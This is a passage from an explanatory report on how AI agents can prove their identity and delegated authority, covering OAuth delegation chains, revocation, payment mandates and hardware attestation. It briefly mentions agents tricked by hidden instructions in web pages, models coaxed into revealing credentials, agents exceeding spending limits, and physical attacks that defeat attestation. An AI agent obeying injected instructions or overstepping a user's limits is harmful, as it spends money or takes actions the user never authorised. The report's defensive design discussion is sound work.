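Senders were slow to adopt the email measures voluntarily. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from anyone who sends their users bulk mail. Google reported later that year that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. The change came quickly because the two companies handled so much of the world's mail that senders had to accept their terms. Spam continued, because spammers can sign their mail too, but mail services could now judge each domain by its record. If agents signed their requests, websites could judge the domains behind them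 in the same way.

### Who decides which agents get in?

A few companies could gain similar power over agents. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Bandara and colleagues report that in July 2025 Cloudflare moved to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner permits them, and introduced a way to charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare employees also helped write both Web Bot Auth drafts. An operator that Cloudflare refuses to recognise could lose access to a large part of the web, though none of this shows that Cloudflare has treated any agent unfairly.

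The working group has discussed this danger from the start. An early *DRAFT Charter* stated that the system should not introduce new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter is milder, saying only that the group will take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Slides the IETF published for the November 2025 meeting distinguish decisions about access, which are already a choke point on the web, from control over identity, which would be a new one.

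Meunier and Major's draft handles identity well, because anyone with a website can publish a key without asking Cloudflare or joining a register. It does little about access decisions, and the charter excludes work on bots' reputations. A small operator can prove its web address and still be shut out if the big security companies let in only the agents on their own lists.

Rescorla and Barnes object to naming agents at all, because a website that can identify every bot can block those that act in the public interest. An employer could block a bot that looks for discriminatory job adverts, and a shop could block one that compares prices. Under their alternative, an organisation called an anchor vets operators and gives each a credential. A bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website learns which anchor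 vouched for the bot, but cannot link the bot's visits or single it out. The website can still limit how many requests each bot makes.

Anonymous credentials make bots less accountable, because a website could not keep a list of banned bots or find out which one had caused damage. These credentials therefore suit bots that read public pages better than agents that log in or spend money, as Ana's does. The working group's July 2026 agenda gave each approach 40 minutes (IETF, 2026).

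Anchors could become gatekeepers too. Rescorla and Barnes expect the system to be simplest with only a few anchors, so that a bot does not need a new credential for every site. They suggest that a large company that delivers pages for many websites could run its own anchor. That company could not tell which enrolled bot was visiting which site, but it could still refuse to enrol a bot.

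## How can an agent prove what it is allowed to do?

A shop can learn from a signed web request which company sent an agent, but not what the agent's user has allowed. Suppose Ana needs a train ticket to Amsterdam for tomorrow. At 15:00 she tells a planning agent to buy one before 18:00 for at most €120. The planning agent finds a suitable train and asks another company's booking agent to buy the ticket for at most €80. Before charging the card it has on file for Ana, the railway needs to know that she agreed to the purchase and that the booking agent is keeping within its limits.

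### A borrowed password or a limited grant

Ana could give the planning agent her railway password. The agent could then do anything she can do on the site, including buying ten tickets or changing her address. Her €120 limit would exist only in her instructions to the agent, so the railway couldn't enforce it. To stop the agent, she would have to change her password.

Typing her card number into the chat is no safer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that staying within her budget would then depend on the AI model behaving as expected and resisting attacks.

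OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use your account, gives the agent its own identity and a limited grant:

1. The planning agent sends Ana to the railway's login page and states what it wants to do.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
3. The railway's login service gives the agent a one-time code.
4. The agent returns the code, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
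5. The agent shows the token to the railway's ticket shop with each request.

An access token is a short digital statement of what its holder may do. Many are signed, so the ticket shop can check them without contacting the login service. The planning agent's token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | What it tells the shop |
|---|---|---|
| *sub* (subject) | Ana's account | Whose authority the agent is using |
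| *client_id* | The planning agent | Which software received the token |
| *aud* (audience) | The railway's ticket shop | Where the token is valid |
| *scope* | Buy tickets | What kind of action it permits |
| *authorization_details* | One ticket, at most €120 | The exact limits |
| *exp* (expiry) | 15:10 | When the token stops working |

The scope is usually a label. A bank that lets an agent read balances but not make payments can express that with a scope. Specifying an amount requires more structure, which an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests provides.

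The token expires at 15:10 although Ana's permission lasts until 18:00. The agent can get a new token every ten minutes until then, and anyone who steals one has little time to use it.

When the planning agent brings in the booking agent, the shop needs to know about both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a field for this called *act*, short for "actor". In the booking agent's token, *sub* still names Ana, while *act* names the booking agent and, nested inside, the planning agent as the previous actor. The shop can then see that the booking agent is acting for Ana and got the job from the planning agent.

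### Turning Ana's request into rules

South and colleagues published their proposal in January 2025 and call its aim authenticated delegation. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. Their design extends OAuth and uses three tokens:

- An ID token says who Ana is. It is the same kind that websites already use when people log in through another company.
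- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which Ana signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

In ordinary OAuth, the evidence that Ana consented is a statement from the login service. If Ana signed the delegation token, her signature would be separate evidence that other companies could check too, as long as they trust the provider that confirms her identity. But she would need a signing key, and most people would have to rely on their phone to store it securely.

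South and colleagues also address the gap between what people say and what computers can enforce. If Ana writes "get me a train ticket before six for up to €120", she could mean that the agent must buy the ticket before 18:00 or that the train must leave by then. It's also unclear whether the €120 includes a booking fee. They propose that a language model turn her sentence into precise rules, which Ana checks and corrects before ordinary software enforces them.

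South and colleagues recommend basing these rules mainly on resources, such as which accounts and websites the agent may use. Listing these is much easier than defining a task like "plan a sensible trip". If someone tricks the agent, it still can't reach anything outside the list. This part of the proposal is convincing because it doesn't depend on the model's good judgement. The translation step is less certain because they left testing its reliability to future work.

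### Asking Ana without asking all the time

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, lead ed., 2025). The report finds that existing OAuth works well when an agent uses tools within one organisation while its user is present. OAuth works less well when agents act hours later, cross into other organisations or hand work to each other.

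The report's main recommendation is that agents stop impersonating their users. Every token should name both the person and the agent, so that a company's logs show who authorized an action and which agent carried it out.

It also covers cases where an agent needs more permission than it has. Suppose the only seats left cost €130. The planning agent can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) to ask the login service for approval, and the service sends a request to Ana's phone. She can approve it on the bus, and the agent can work on other parts of her trip while it waits.

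Asking for approval stops working if the requests come too often. South describes a marketing agent that moves an advertising budget around, making hundreds of changes in seconds. Nobody can read hundreds of requests, so people start approving them without looking. Otsuka and colleagues also conclude that CIBA cannot keep up with autonomous agents. The report's solution is to set limits in advance for routine actions and ask only about unusual ones. Ana's agent would then contact her only if it couldn't find a ticket for €120 or less.

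The report leaves open the common case of a team sharing an agent in a group chat where some members can see confidential files and others can't. No widely used protocol can handle an agent that acts for several people with different permissions.

### Building on existing standards

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that agents need few new protocols. Their IETF draft, whose authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, treats an agent like any other running software. It combines OAuth with short-lived credentials of the kind SPIFFE issues.

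The draft adds several rules that matter for agents in particular:

- The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because someone could trick it into revealing them. Other parts of the agent's software use them instead.
- If Ana clicks "yes" in a chat window, that alone does not authorize a purchase. The login service has to record her approval and issue a matching grant.
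- Logs must record the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the decision and the time, and must reveal any tampering.

It also recommends transaction tokens for use inside a company. When passing Ana's order to its payment system, the railway's shop would exchange the access token for one valid only for this order at this price. Someone who found that token in a log file could not use it to buy a more expensive ticket.

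IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which explains the thinking behind the draft, says the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, disagrees. He told the IETF's OAuth working group in June 2026 that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents, according to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He is promoting another protocol, AAuth.

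Kasselman and colleagues have the stronger argument when one agent has one grant, because OAuth already does nearly everything Ana needs. The booking agent is harder to accommodate with OAuth.

### Passing €80 to another agent

The planning agent may pass on only what it has. If Ana's grant permits the actions *S*, up to the amount *m*, until the time *t*, then a grant made from it with limits *S*′, *m*′ and *t*′ is valid only if

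*S*′ ⊆ *S*, *m*′ ≤ *m* and *t*′ ≤ *t*.

The first condition means that the old grant must also allow every action the new one allows. A grant of €80 until 17:30 passes, but a grant of €150 or one that lasts until 19:00 fails. The new grant's limits apply even where the old grant allowed more. If the booking agent has the €80 grant and finds a seat for €85, the shop must refuse the order, even though Ana would have paid €120. The planning agent would have to issue a new grant.

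| Who checks | When | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's login service | Ana approves the planning agent | Her login, the agent's credentials and the limits she accepts |
| Railway's login service | The planning agent delegates | That its grant is still valid, that the new limits fit inside the old ones, and whether Ana must approve the new agent |
| Booking agent | It receives the grant | That the grant covers the ticket it intends to buy |
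| Railway's ticket shop | The booking agent places the order | The signatures, the sender, the expiry time, the price and whether Ana has cancelled |

The *act* field gives the shop too little information for a full check. Prasad (2026) notes that the standard treats earlier actors as information only and has no rule for validating the path between them. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the field names the agents but not the limits at each step. The shop would see that the booking agent may spend €80 but not that the planning agent's own limit was €120. The login service also fills in the field by itself, so the planning agent could later deny that it had delegated anything.

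Their draft proposes a chain of records, one for each time an agent passes on authority. Each record states which agent gave the authority, which agent received it and when, and can include the limits. The login service signs each record, and the delegating agent can also sign it. The shop checks that the agent that received authority in one record is the one that passed it on in the next. If an issuer has revoked the identity of any agent in the chain, the whole chain becomes invalid.

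Each record in a chain adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five can take up 5 kilobytes, and many web servers reject requests with more than 8 kilobytes of headers. Liu and colleagues recommend a limit of five steps. Every company along the chain may also learn Ana's account name and which agents she uses. The draft suggests giving her a different pseudonym at each company.

Checking that each grant is smaller than the one before doesn't limit the total. If the planning agent gave €80 each to two booking agents, both grants would be within Ana's €120, but together the agents could spend €160. Liu and colleagues cover only chains in a single line and leave more complicated arrangements for later. The railway therefore needs to keep a running total for Ana's original grant, or refuse to sell more than one ticket under it.

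Different companies may also describe permissions differently. One might write "buy tickets" and another "rail purchase", and Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing them. A computer can easily tell that €80 is less than €120, but it needs an agreed list of terms to tell whether one company's "travel booking" is narrower than another's. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) finds that companies often invent their own conventions, so a service can't reliably tell who authorized an outside request.

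### What happens if Ana cancels?

At 16:10 Ana's meeting moves to a video call and she cancels the trip. The booking agent already has a token:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:00 | Ana approves up to €120 until 18:00 |
| 16:05 | The booking agent receives an €80 token that expires at 16:15 |
| 16:10 | Ana cancels |
| 16:12 | The booking agent orders a €74 ticket |
| 16:15 | The token expires, and the login service refuses to issue another |

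Under Liu and colleagues' draft, cancelling Ana's original grant makes every later grant invalid, but the ticket shop has to find out about the cancellation. If it checks the token with the login service at 16:12, it refuses the order, whereas if it checks only the signature and expiry time, it sells a ticket that Ana no longer wants. The draft recommends tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, which limits how long a shop could keep accepting a cancelled one. A shop should check with the login service before it takes money, because a brief delay is much better than a disputed payment. A short expiry time is enough for looking up timetables.

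If the booking agent had bought the ticket at 16:08, cancelling the grant would not have undone the purchase. Ana would have had to ask for a refund under the railway's usual rules.

Cancellation is harder when agents can create grants without contacting the login service. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token whose holder can make a narrower version offline. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a similar chain in which the service checks every link and rejects the whole chain if any link widens the limits. These designs are fast and still work when the login service is down. However, the railway may not know the booking agent exists until the agent places an order.

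Older tokens of this kind, called macaroons, have another drawback. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) explains that services check macaroons with a shared secret, so anyone who can check one can also create one, as with HMAC codes for aircraft. The draft uses public-key signatures instead.

South calls revocation a critical and largely unsolved problem, especially for tokens that agents have narrowed offline. If such a token lasted until 18:00 and the shop never checked whether it had been revoked, the booking agent could buy a ticket almost two hours after Ana cancelled. One remedy is for login services to send warnings through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. Another is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. With a limit of one purchase, Ana would pay for at most one unwanted ticket if she cancelled late.

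### Signed mandates for payments

An access token shows the ticket shop what an agent may do. If Ana disputes the charge a month later, her bank will want evidence of what she agreed to. Payment companies are developing signed mandates to provide that evidence.

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 after developing it with payment companies. As South describes it, the protocol uses two signed records:

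- **Intent Mandate.** This records Ana's instructions, such as one ticket to Amsterdam tomorrow for at most €120, bought before 18:00.
- **Cart Mandate.** This records the exact purchase, such as a €74 seat on the 9:10 train.

If Ana is available, she approves the purchase by signing the Cart Mandate. If she has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate for her only if the ticket meets every condition in the Intent Mandate. In a dispute, the bank can compare the two mandates.

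Ana's signature can come from a passkey, the replacement for passwords that the FIDO Alliance promotes. Her phone signs with the passkey's private key only after she unlocks it, for example with her fingerprint. At login, the phone signs a random challenge from the website, which shows that she was there but not what she wanted to buy. Secure Payment Confirmation, a web specification built on the same technology, shows her the amount and the payee and includes both in what the phone signs, so the signature is evidence that she consented to that particular payment. When she won't be there for the purchase, she has to sign the limits in advance.

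Mandates are good evidence of whether an agent kept to its limits, but weaker evidence that Ana got what she wanted. If her Intent Mandate didn't mention the time of day, a 5:40 train would satisfy it. A valid mandate also can't show that the agent was still following her instructions and that nobody had hijacked it.

Some shops will never have dealt with Ana. South describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so an agent can register with a new shop and pay in a single step.

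### Which company stands behind an agent?

If a company's purchasing agent orders €50,000 of steel, the seller needs to know that the company exists and that someone with the right authority approved the order. Kech (2026) argues in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* that the law already assigns responsibility in such cases, but that there is no fast way to prove which organisation is behind an agent and who authorized it.

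Kech heads the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). It oversees the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code created after the 2008 financial crisis to identify companies and other organisations. Kech told Trade Treasury Payments that there are 3 million LEIs, which is enough for capital markets but covers only a small share of the world's businesses.

Anyone can copy an LEI onto an invoice, so the code identifies a company but doesn't prove that the sender represents it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed digital version, which a company can also use to give its officers credentials for their roles. Hood (2026) proposes extending these credentials to agents. The seller of the steel would check a chain of credentials from the company to its finance director and from her to the purchasing agent.

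GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an Agent Mandate Credential for the last step, which would state what the agent may do and for which company. The paper acknowledges that relying on an outside body to issue each credential could be too slow, because companies may create agents for tasks that take minutes and may need to change or cancel their permissions just as quickly. The vLEI seems best suited to proving the company's identity, which rarely changes, while the company issues its agents' permissions itself.

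The vLEI would help Ana less. The railway could use it to confirm which company runs the booking agent, but Ana is a person and has no LEI, so the railway would still need her own approval.

### What is already in use?

GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments by agents in production since December 2025. This shows that their systems work with real money, but not how many people use them or how often payments go wrong. Visa's system includes a protocol for recognising trusted agents, and Mastercard's includes Verifiable Intent, which records what the customer asked for. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block's production deployment of SPIFFE also includes OAuth. Hardt told the June meeting that AAuth had three deployments, with four more on the way.

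There is less evidence for using vLEIs with agents. The Bank for International Settlements worked with commercial banks and financial technology companies to test the vLEI in Project Aperta, a prototype for sharing financial data across borders. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* mentions AI agents only as a possible later use. GLEIF's paper describes two pilots, one for paying suppliers and one for buying data for background checks on companies, but both are still concepts.

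| System | Stage | Includes agents? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth with SPIFFE at Block | In production | Yes |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent payments | In production since December 2025 | Yes |
| AAuth | Three deployments by June 2026 | Yes |
| vLEI in Project Aperta | Tested prototype | No |
| GLEIF's Agent Mandate Credential | Proposal with two pilot concepts | Yes |

None of these deployments is evidence that a shop can check a long chain of agents from different companies.

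### No deployed standard for long chains

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues assessed how well ten standards, regulations and guidance documents meet agents' needs. They rated only one as ready for production.

| Document | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and the related WIMSE standards | Available | Identify running software but don't say what it may do |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial | Doesn't cover chains of several agents |
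| Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools | Partial | Leaves identity out by design |
| A2A | Partial | Protects messages but has gaps in permissions and consent |
| OpenID Foundation's work on agents | Partial | Relies on asking people for approval |
| Kasselman and colleagues' draft | Partial | Was still an early design |
| SAML, an older standard for logging in at work | Fails | Assumes a person at a browser |
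| eIDAS 2.0, the EU law on digital identity wallets | For people | Covers citizens, not agents |
| NIST's concept paper | Directional | Has no instructions for implementing it |
| OWASP's list of ten security risks for agents | Directional | Doesn't define a way to prove identity |

"Directional" means that the ideas are sound but too general to build from.

They also describe five gaps that no current technology closes. The most fundamental, they say, is that correct signatures and proofs don't show whether an agent is acting for a legitimate purpose. Another is that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorized which agent to do what at the third or fourth step of delegation. OAuth handles a single step well, such as the one between Ana and her planning agent. Companies also have limited visibility into how their agents work together. In the Gravitee survey that Otsuka and colleagues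 cite, only 24.4% of organisations said they could see all communication between their agents.

Many people have tried to fill the gap since. At the OAuth group's meeting in June, George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation. He said there were more than he could process, even with an AI model's help, and asked how many were deployed and how many were AI-generated. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number of drafts reflects interest, not agreement. Fletcher also said agents need something more capable than the *sub* and *act* fields.

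According to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the OAuth group received a new charter in June that explicitly includes agents acting for users. By September the IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identity for running software, had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft. Otsuka and colleagues had criticised an early version because its security section contained only "TODO". The July version fills in that section, but mostly by referring readers to other standards. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) already adapts the framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer.

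These steps improve the parts that already worked best. The IETF proposals that would record the limits at each step, such as Liu and colleagues', are still drafts by individuals. Pieter Kasselman told the June meeting that some of the longer-term changes could take nearly a decade because they require replacing infrastructure. Until then, the railway's safest choice is to keep chains short. It could require the booking agent to get its own approval from Ana, which OAuth can already handle, though she would get one more message on her phone.

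## Can hardware prove which software an agent is running?

Hardware can provide good evidence of which software a machine has loaded, as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware. Suppose the railway has tested version 4 of the booking agent and lets only that version buy tickets. The agent's token contains its spending limit but doesn't show whether the operator has switched to version 5 or an intruder has altered version 4. Asking the agent for its version number doesn't help, because altered software can give any answer. With attestation, a part of the machine that the agent's software can't change reports which software was loaded.

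### How a chip records what a machine loads

Most modern servers and business computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip or a protected part of the main processor. A TPM stores secret keys and has a set of registers, typically 24, that record what the machine has loaded since it last started.

The record comes from measured start-up, in which each piece of software measures the next before running it. Measuring a program means computing its hash, which changes if anything in the program changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes a machine that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system, which can then measure applications such as the booking agent.

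The TPM combines each measurement with the value already in the register:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software can modify a register only by adding a measurement, so it can't write a value of its choice, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents open-source start-up software.

A simplified version of the rule shows why the final value depends on every component. Suppose the register starts at 0 and, for each component, the TPM multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. In the last column, someone has altered the bootloader, so its measurement is 88 instead of 87.

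| Component | Measurement | Register, original software | Register, altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 87 or 88 | 859 | 860 |
| Booking agent | 655 | 284 | 315 |

The agent is identical in both cases, but the final value changes from 284 to 315.

The toy rule is easy to cheat. Whoever altered the bootloader could also alter the agent until its measurement was 624, which would bring the register back to 284. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256. Arthur and Challener add in *Platform Configuration Registers* that because the hash is one-way, nobody can remove a measurement from the record.

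The final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of its measurements. Anyone checking the machine can repeat the calculation from the log, and if someone has edited the log, the result won't match the register. Developers have to keep anything that varies from one start to the next, such as the clock or the battery level, out of the measurements, because otherwise the final value would change even when the software hadn't.

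A TPM records what the machine loaded but doesn't stop altered software from running. On request, it signs the register values that hold this record with one of its keys. The signed report is called a quote.

### Who checks the evidence?

The railway's ticket shop is unlikely to know what the registers of another company's server should contain. The architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, which the IETF published in January 2023 as RFC 9334, therefore separates the party that judges the evidence from the party that acts on the verdict:

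| Role | In the railway's case | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the booking agent | Produces signed evidence |
| Verifier | A checking service that the railway trusts | Compares the evidence with the expected values |
| Relying party | The railway | Decides whether to accept the order |
| Endorser | The maker of the TPM | Vouches for the chip and its key |
| Reference value provider | The operator or an outside auditor | Supplies the expected values |

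One draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge attestation evidence itself.

The verdict can reach the railway in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to the railway, as a traveller shows a passport. The server can show the same verdict to other shops. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the railway, which forwards it to the verifier. This takes longer for each order, but the verdict is more recent.

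The operator could save a quote while the server is running version 4, install version 5, and then present the old quote. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh nonce, which the TPM includes in the new quote. The saved quote contains an older nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. If the server started on Monday and an intruder altered the running agent on Wednesday, a quote signed on Thursday could still contain Monday's measurements. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a machine's state can change immediately after the machine produces its evidence. Attestation is therefore better at detecting software replaced before start-up than at detecting an attack on a running program.

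### Protected computing on processors and AI chips

Many agents run on cloud servers shared with other customers' programs. The cloud company controls the server's main software, so its staff could normally read or alter what an agent is doing. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine with encrypted memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor measures the virtual machine's contents at launch and signs the result.

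An AI model usually runs on a chip separate from the processor, with its own protected environment. Intel says customers therefore had to get evidence from two services, one for each chip, and that it now offers a combined check with Nvidia for the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

These checks don't automatically cover a model's weights. The software that loads the weights has to hash them too and add the result to the evidence. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one on the card. Hashing the weights would fill this gap, but the model provider would also have to publish the expected hash. If the booking agent calls a model on another company's servers, evidence about the agent's own server doesn't cover that model, so the railway would need evidence from both companies.

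Attestation can also protect a model from theft. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices containing an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation.

### Keys that cannot leave the machine

A TPM can generate a key pair internally and never release the private key. The operator registers the public key with the railway. If someone copies the agent's files to another server, the copy has the same code, settings and memories, but that server's TPM can't produce signatures that match the registered key. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an agent is unique without binding it to hardware in some way.

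The railway also needs to know that the key is in a TPM and not in an ordinary file. A TPM contains an endorsement key, for which its maker normally issues a certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2026) sets out the certificate's format. The railway or its verifier can use the certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine and that the registered key belongs to that chip.

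A hardware-bound key identifies a machine rather than a single copy of an agent. Fifty copies on the same server could all use the same TPM. An intruder who controls the server can also use the TPM to sign data, but can't copy the key off it and loses access once the operator regains control. Operators can reduce this risk by making the key work only while certain TPM registers hold approved values. If the machine starts with an altered bootloader, the values won't match and the key won't work.

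Binding an agent to one machine is inconvenient in a cloud, where software may move between servers several times a day. SPIFFE, the framework for identifying running software, uses short-lived identities instead. Booth and colleagues describe SPIRE, a widely used implementation of it. SPIRE issues an identity as follows:

1. A SPIRE program on the server proves to a central service which machine it is on. It can use the TPM for this, or an identity document from the cloud company.
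2. When the booking agent starts, the SPIRE program checks details such as which file it came from and which account is running it.
3. If the details match an entry that the operator has registered, the agent receives a certificate. By default this lasts an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.

If the agent moves to another server, SPIRE repeats its checks of the server and the agent there. SPIRE calls both checks attestation, but the agent check usually relies on what the operating system reports, not on hardware. The agent's private key is normally in the server's ordinary memory, so a thief who copied the key and the certificate could use them until the certificate expired.

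Booth and colleagues ask whether agents' identities should be tied to specific hardware and how to enforce this. The best compromise seems to be tying the machine's key to its hardware and giving the agent a short-lived certificate. That way, a copied agent can't get new certificates on an unknown machine, but an honest operator can still move its software.

### Approved software can still cause harm

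If every check succeeds, the railway has good evidence that a genuine machine loaded the approved code or weights, but the machine may still be compromised. How far the railway can trust the code depends on who approved it and how carefully they reviewed it. If the operator supplies the expected values, a match shows only that the server loaded what the operator says it should load. An independent auditor's approval would be stronger evidence that the code is safe, but the auditor would have to repeat the review for every new version.

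Attestation can't show that the agent will obey Ana either. Agents can respond differently to the same request, so an approved agent might keep to her €80 limit on Monday and try to exceed it on Tuesday.

The agent's inputs may also be false or malicious. If a website lists the wrong departure time, the agent may buy a useless ticket while running the software the railway approved. If someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, its code and weights are unchanged, so the evidence still matches the approved software.

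Being healthy also doesn't give a machine permission to do anything in particular. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that lets only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, the railway would still need proof that Ana had agreed to the purchase.

Hardware can fail a check even when nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA reports that some of its Hopper AI chips could fail attestation after a routine repair that switched off faulty memory channels. The repair changed the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new ones as legitimate. The railway should therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate or ask for other evidence.

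### AI services that use attestation

The best-known AI services that use attestation do so to protect users from the company running the service. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has handled some AI requests from iPhones since 2024. Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can inspect it, and a phone sends its request only to a server that proves it is running a published version. Meta's Private Processing uses a similar approach for AI features in WhatsApp. In both cases, the user's phone is the relying party and the company's server produces the evidence. A railway checking a visiting agent would reverse these roles, so these services don't show how well such checks would work between companies that don't know each other.

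A chip's protected mode can have little effect on performance. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues compared language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips with this mode on and off. The loss of performance was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the larger models and longer texts. Most of the loss came from moving data between the processor and the AI chip. In protected mode, these data pass through an extra buffer in encrypted form, according to Nvidia's release notes. The performance figures leave out the work of approving new software versions and keeping a verifier up to date, which may well burden a small operator more than the lost computing time.

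In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a more serious problem in a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A user's device could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one, because the protocol checked the software's integrity but didn't establish which machine was at the other end. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the problem. It affected Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. An IETF working group is now including formal verification, a mathematical analysis of a protocol's design, in its standards work in this area.

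### When the operator owns the machine

All these checks rely on accurate reports from the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection on current Intel and AMD servers. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists Nvidia's system as affected too. SecurityWeek explains that Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on protected virtual machines on the processor, so breaking the processor's protection also broke the AI chip's attestation.

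In September 2026, another team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google presented a stronger result. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), an attacker who controlled a server's software and had brief physical access could make an untrusted virtual machine pass Intel's check as a trusted one. The processors could confirm that data in memory were encrypted, but not that they were the latest version. Designers had left out the second check so the protection could cover cloud servers' large memories.

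In response to the 2025 work, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says that such attacks are out of scope. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a different flaw that requires physical access, which AMD fixed as an extra precaution.

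The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company. The company guards its buildings, and the bank mainly wants protection from other customers, intruders and dishonest administrators working remotely. The position helps the railway much less if the booking agent's operator keeps the server in its own office, because the operator the railway wants to check then has unlimited physical access to the server. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not the same devices in someone else's hands.

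| Where the agent runs | Who has physical access | How much the evidence is worth to the railway |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company's data centre | The cloud company's staff | Strong, unless those staff help the operator |
| The operator's own building | The operator | Weak if the operator has a reason to cheat |
| Ana's laptop | Ana | Weak against Ana, better against remote intruders |

The railway would also need to know which of these cases applied, and the measurements alone don't show where a machine is. It could accept only machines that a cloud company confirms are in its data centres, but it would then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

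Some flaws can be exploited without physical access. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported research showing that a malicious cloud host could forge the attestation reports of AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the flaw, most of them from November and December 2025, and the version values that a repaired server processor should report. A verifier can therefore reject machines that lack the fix. In August TechSpot described two flaws in AMD's TPM software that could allow false attestation keys. Exploiting either one requires privileged access to the machine, so an outsider on the internet poses little danger, but an operator has that access to its own server.

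Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company issues updated components after flaws like these and says that all relevant parties must deploy them for attestation to remain useful. If the railway's verifier requires the new version immediately, honest operators that haven't updated yet will fail the check, but delaying the requirement means accepting machines with a known flaw.

Better hardware may eventually make physical attacks harder. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection against tampering into the silicon. This appears to apply to Versal Gen 2, a line of programmable chips, and not to the server processors the researchers tested.

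### Dependence, exclusion and privacy

Attestation gives chip makers a lot of influence. Nvidia runs a service that checks evidence from its chips, another that supplies the expected values and a third that reports revoked certificates. Customers can also run an Nvidia verifier themselves, but they still depend on Nvidia for the certificates and expected values. If Nvidia revoked a certificate by mistake, an honest operator could lose access to every service that required attestation.

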